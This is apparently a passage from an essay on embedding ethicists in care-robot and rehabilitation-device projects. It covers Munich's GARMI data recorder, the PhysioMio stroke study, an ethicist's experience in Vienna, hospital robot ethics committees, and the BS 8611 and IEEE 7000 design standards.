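Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time embedded ethicist for the whole of a project. They admit that many projects cannot afford this, particularly in poorer countries, and advise those projects to embed an ethicist only for selected phases. They describe nine methods for embedded ethicists, most borrowed from social science, such as interviews, focus groups and observation of researchers at work. In one kind of interview, the ethicist asks engineers how they came to their subject and what they think their work is for. At Geriatronics, these interviews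 showed how the engineers imagined health care and how this had influenced the robots they chose to build.

### Asking nurses for more than acceptance

The embedded researchers soon criticised how the initiative dealt with health workers. Roboticists visited a local care provider and a nursing school, where they showed videos of their research, told people there was nothing to fear from the robot, and had them operate a robot arm in a simulated remote examination. They also asked for feedback, but Breuer and colleagues thought the main purpose was to get nurses to accept the robot. Roboticists learn little about nursing from such a visit.

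The project brought three roboticists and three nursing experts together for a workshop in which they built care robots from LEGO bricks. Each group explained the values behind its model, and everyone then agreed on a framework for responsible research. According to Willem and colleagues, the framework included involving users, considering ethical issues early, and values such as compassion, autonomy and transparency, and it guided the work that followed. But it is so general that an engineer could agree with all of it and still not know what GARMI should do when a patient refuses to get up.

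Focus groups with nursing students produced more specific advice. The students had no experience with robots, but when the researchers described particular uses, the students suggested alternative setups that the team had not thought of and that would matter in practice. Willem and colleagues do not describe these suggestions or say whether the engineers adopted them.

### GARMI's data recorder

The clearest change to a robot came from a joint study of how to design GARMI more responsibly. Breuer and colleagues describe what each field contributed.

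1. The ethicists had been studying what it means to be responsible for what a robot does.
2. The lawyers drew attention to a more immediate concern, accountability after an accident. Somebody would have to reconstruct what had happened from stored data.
3. The roboticists proposed a data recorder.
4. The social scientists led focus groups with health workers and members of the public. They concluded that nurses, older users and others should be able to understand the recording, as well as technical experts.
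5. The team designed a recorder that stores as little data as possible, with a tool that displays the recorded events visually.

This is better evidence than a list of principles, because it connects a particular feature to the people who asked for it. But RoboLaw's lawyers and engineers had suggested a black box for care robots about ten years earlier without working inside a robotics laboratory, so the basic idea evidently did not require embedding. Embedding seems to have added the display, which could make a difference to a nurse. If only the manufacturer's engineers can read the recording, she has to accept their account of whose mistake injured the patient. Breuer and colleagues do not report a test in which nurses used the display to investigate an accident.

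The recorder also does not change how GARMI behaves towards patients. It helps people find out why the robot dropped someone, but it gives the robot no rule for avoiding this. The collaboration's main product therefore belongs more to the ethics of robots than to ethics for robots.

### Stroke patients and a wearable sensor

A more recent TUM study shows embedded ethics on a smaller scale. For *Implications for Care Relationships in Technology-Supported Stroke Rehabilitation*, Bechtel, Buyx and Zimmermann (2026) worked alongside the developers of PhysioMio, which is a wearable device rather than a robot. It detects muscle activity so that stroke patients can train at home while a therapist follows their progress. The researchers interviewed 13 patients and seven physical therapists before a prototype existed, using pictures and descriptions. They reported the findings to the developers at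 regular meetings.

Patients liked the idea of training on their own but did not want to lose their therapist. Some people worried about receiving too much information, and they disagreed about whether comparison with other patients would motivate them. Bechtel and colleagues report that, in response, the developers adjusted how detailed the data should be for different purposes and reconsidered whether to show comparisons at all.

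These changes are modest, but they came early, when the device was still easy to change. The study also included patients, for whom the nurses and therapists in such projects cannot simply speak, though none of these patients had severe cognitive impairments. Bechtel, the medical student who did the interviews, found it easier to talk to the therapists, who shared her professional language, than to the patients, who needed more prompting. An ethicist who relies on such interviews could easily give the therapists' views more weight merely because they expressed them more fully. Bechtel took a course in interviewing, and an experienced colleague regularly checked her transcripts and advised her.

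### What went wrong in Munich

Responsible Robotics joined the Geriatronics Initiative two years after it began. Breuer and colleagues regret missing the formative stage, though they arrived while the first GARMI prototype was still being developed and were able to influence design choices. By then, the initiative had already decided to build a humanoid service robot for older people. The joint study was about how to design such robots more responsibly, which presupposes that somebody should build them.

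The researchers had also prepared ordinary scenarios based on current work for the focus groups, but members of the public kept turning to superintelligence or to robots that would replace nurses entirely. This disappointed the roboticists, who wanted advice about GARMI. The social scientists were less troubled because they found the digression interesting in itself. The groups with health professionals gave more useful answers, probably because a nurse can compare a described robot with her last shift. The public's fear that robots would replace nurses was still relevant. Patients and relatives in the PfleKoRo interviews had raised it too, and a researcher who treats it as a distraction may miss what people most want to say.

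Different vocabularies caused trouble throughout. One roboticist told the group about having to learn to explain research to people outside the field. Willem and colleagues now recommend agreeing on key terms at the start, having ethicists learn the basics of the technology and the medical field, and using highly concrete examples, since engineers lose interest in discussions that do not seem relevant to their work. They draw these rules partly from *Toward best practices in embedded ethics* (Tigard, Braun and colleagues, 2023). Responsible Robotics trained its roboticists and lawyers to run focus groups. Afterwards they seemed more open to the concerns of nurses and others, which Breuer and colleagues call "tentative evidence" that such training works.

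The harm to people's careers proved harder to reduce. Doctoral candidates did much of the work, and they found it harder to take on as their degrees progressed. A robotics doctorate is awarded for research in robotics, and a week spent teaching a joint course with lawyers does little to earn one. Breuer and colleagues want universities to reward such work, but they had found no remedy themselves and could only offer one another sympathy.

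Health workers had a smaller role in the project than any of the academic fields. The grant supported a law group but no nursing group, and apart from the medical ethicists, most members knew little about health care at the start. Nurses contributed through interviews, focus groups and the LEGO workshop. A nurse who attends one workshop can correct misunderstandings that come up that day, but not those that arise in later planning meetings. For a nurse to take part as the ethicists did, her hospital would have to release her from some of her shifts and the project would have to pay for her replacement.

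All of this comes from people who took part in the projects and had reasons to think well of them. Breuer and colleagues acknowledge a common complaint that the literature on such collaborations contains little about how they affect technology. According to TUM's *New co-authored paper*, a notice about a 2024 article by members of the team, long-term studies would be needed to confirm the benefits of embedded ethics with much confidence.

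### One ethicist among roboticists in Vienna

Unlike the Munich ethicists, Jesse de Pagter had no fellow ethicists on his project. He was an ethicist and social scientist at TU Wien, working on collaborative robots, robot arms that can work safely beside people without a fence. The project aimed to make these arms available to amateurs, including one person who wanted to program an arm to give neck massages. It ran workshops in a factory training centre and in a makerspace, a shared workshop for artists and hobbyists.

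De Pagter (2023) observed workshops and meetings, and talked to the other project members. He found them well-meaning and well informed about the controversies over robots, and they had settled most of the project's values before he arrived. This left him unsure what he was supposed to add. He struggled to predict ethical problems because he could not tell what the engineers would do next. Raising problems that had not yet occurred also seemed mostly out of place to a team with technical goals to meet.

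The engineers also had a different idea of good research. They were used to repeatable laboratory experiments that produce numbers, whereas an ethicist's argument produces no numbers and cannot be repeated like an experiment. De Pagter suggests that ethicists learn methods such as systematic observation of people with robots, which engineers are more likely to recognise as a contribution. This might improve ethicists' standing, but partly because they would be working as social scientists. Observation can show that people enjoy a massage from a robot arm, but someone must still judge whether the risk is acceptable.

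De Pagter had the most success when he discussed words his colleagues already used. "Democratization" had helped the project get funding, but members meant different things by it. Some roboticists wanted more uses for the arms, one wanted to question who decides on their design, and the trainers wanted people to lose their fear of robots. Asking what the word meant let him raise political questions without sounding like an inspector. He doesn't report any change to a robot as a result of these conversations.

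### Independence and the power to stop

De Pagter also describes a conflict between cooperating with a project and criticising it. An ethicist could be helpful in meetings and publish criticism separately, but De Pagter thinks this puts all the responsibility on the engineers, although the ethicist took part in the work too. Breuer and colleagues cite social scientists working in laboratories who felt that their relationship with the scientists there was deceptive, because they avoided naming problems that might harm their research.

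Separate funding like bidt's makes it easier for an ethicist to be frank, since the robotics group cannot cut off her salary. But she still needs to stay on good terms with the group to keep visiting its laboratory, and separate funding does not ensure that she asks basic questions. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* observes that in embedded ethics, the problems that come up during engineering determine what the ethicists discuss. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, which reviews a project with its own embedded ethicists, warns that such closeness may leave more fundamental questions undiscussed. In a care robot project, one such question would be whether to spend the money on nurses instead.

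McLennan and colleagues say that ethicists should not assume that technology is the best solution, and that a team should agree at the beginning on who makes decisions and how to handle disagreements. They leave each project to choose whether the lead developer keeps the final say, as a doctor does after taking advice from a hospital ethicist, or the team shares decisions more equally. Breuer and colleagues describe good working relationships in detail but give no rule for cases where an ethicist thinks that GARMI should not enter a nursing home.

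The published version of the York method is clearer on this point, since it requires the team to cancel the project if participants cannot agree on the rules. That would be hard for a company that has spent millions on a robot. McLennan and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as an example of how unequal power can be between a business and an ethicist it employs. They expect regulation or certification will sometimes be necessary to keep embedded ethics from becoming "ethics washing", in which a company employs ethicists mainly to look responsible.

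A weaker rule might help where nobody will accept a veto. If an ethicist or a nurse objects to a feature, the lead developer could still go ahead, but only after writing down the objection and the reason for rejecting it. McLennan and colleagues already want teams to report their disagreements and unresolved issues, as far as trade secrets allow. A hospital could then read the objection before deciding whether to buy the robot.

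### Committees in hospitals

Many hospitals have a clinical ethics committee, which advises staff on difficult cases and sometimes on policy. *Ethical Design and Use of Robotic Care of the Elderly* (Johnston, 2022) discusses V. K. Blake's proposal for robot ethics committees, which could be new bodies or branches of existing ones. Such a committee would write policies that staff must follow and advise on particular patients. It might consider whether to use a robot with someone who cannot consent, whether the patient benefits overall, and how buying robots affects the budget and staffing.

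Johnston supports the idea because she doubts that designers can deal with every ethical issue in advance. A robot that reminds a man to take his tablets may be good for him if his nurse still visits, but the same robot, running the same software, may be bad for him if the hospital uses it to replace her visits. A committee could, for example, allow PfleKoRo's arm on a ward only if the number of nurses on each shift stays the same.

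A hospital committee's main disadvantage is that it reviews a robot late, when it can refuse the robot or restrict its use but cannot change the design, for example by adding a sensor. McLennan and colleagues make a similar complaint about research ethics committees, which often see medical AI only when clinical trials begin and much of the development is over. Hospital committees might have some influence on design if many of them refused the same robot for the same reason, since the manufacturer would want to know why.

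Johnston sees other limits. Committees would exist only in institutions willing to run them, and staff may resent another committee. They would not cover robots that people buy for their own homes, where she expects oversight to become more urgent as prices fall. Protection there would depend largely on the older person's informed consent, which she calls "illusory" because the information is complicated, the person's memory may be failing, and relatives who are tired of caring may press for a robot. Johnston proposes the committees but does not describe a hospital that has tried one.

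### Standards for the design process

A standard can reach companies that would not invite an ethicist into the laboratory. BS 8611, the British standard that PfleKoRo used, first appeared in 2016, and the current edition dates from 2023. Its risk assessment treats ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy, much as engineers treat physical ones. This is a sensible way to overcome the difference in vocabulary that troubled de Pagter, because engineers who have done a safety assessment already know the steps.

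IEEE 7000, which an international association of engineers published in 2021, prescribes a longer process. The team first explores how people would use the system and whom it would affect. It then uses several ethical theories to identify and rank the values at stake, and turns those values into requirements. The team designs the system to reduce the risk of failing to meet these requirements, and keeps the people affected informed throughout. The standard also assigns roles, including a "value lead" who guides the team through the ethical analysis. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The standard resembles value sensitive design in its use of values, but a company can write a numbered standard into a supplier's contract much more easily than a research method.

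Both standards describe a process, so a company can follow every step and still make a poor choice. If nobody on the team has turned a patient in bed, the team may carefully document the risk of a broken bone but rate it too low. In PfleKoRo, a nurse in one of the focus groups raised this risk.
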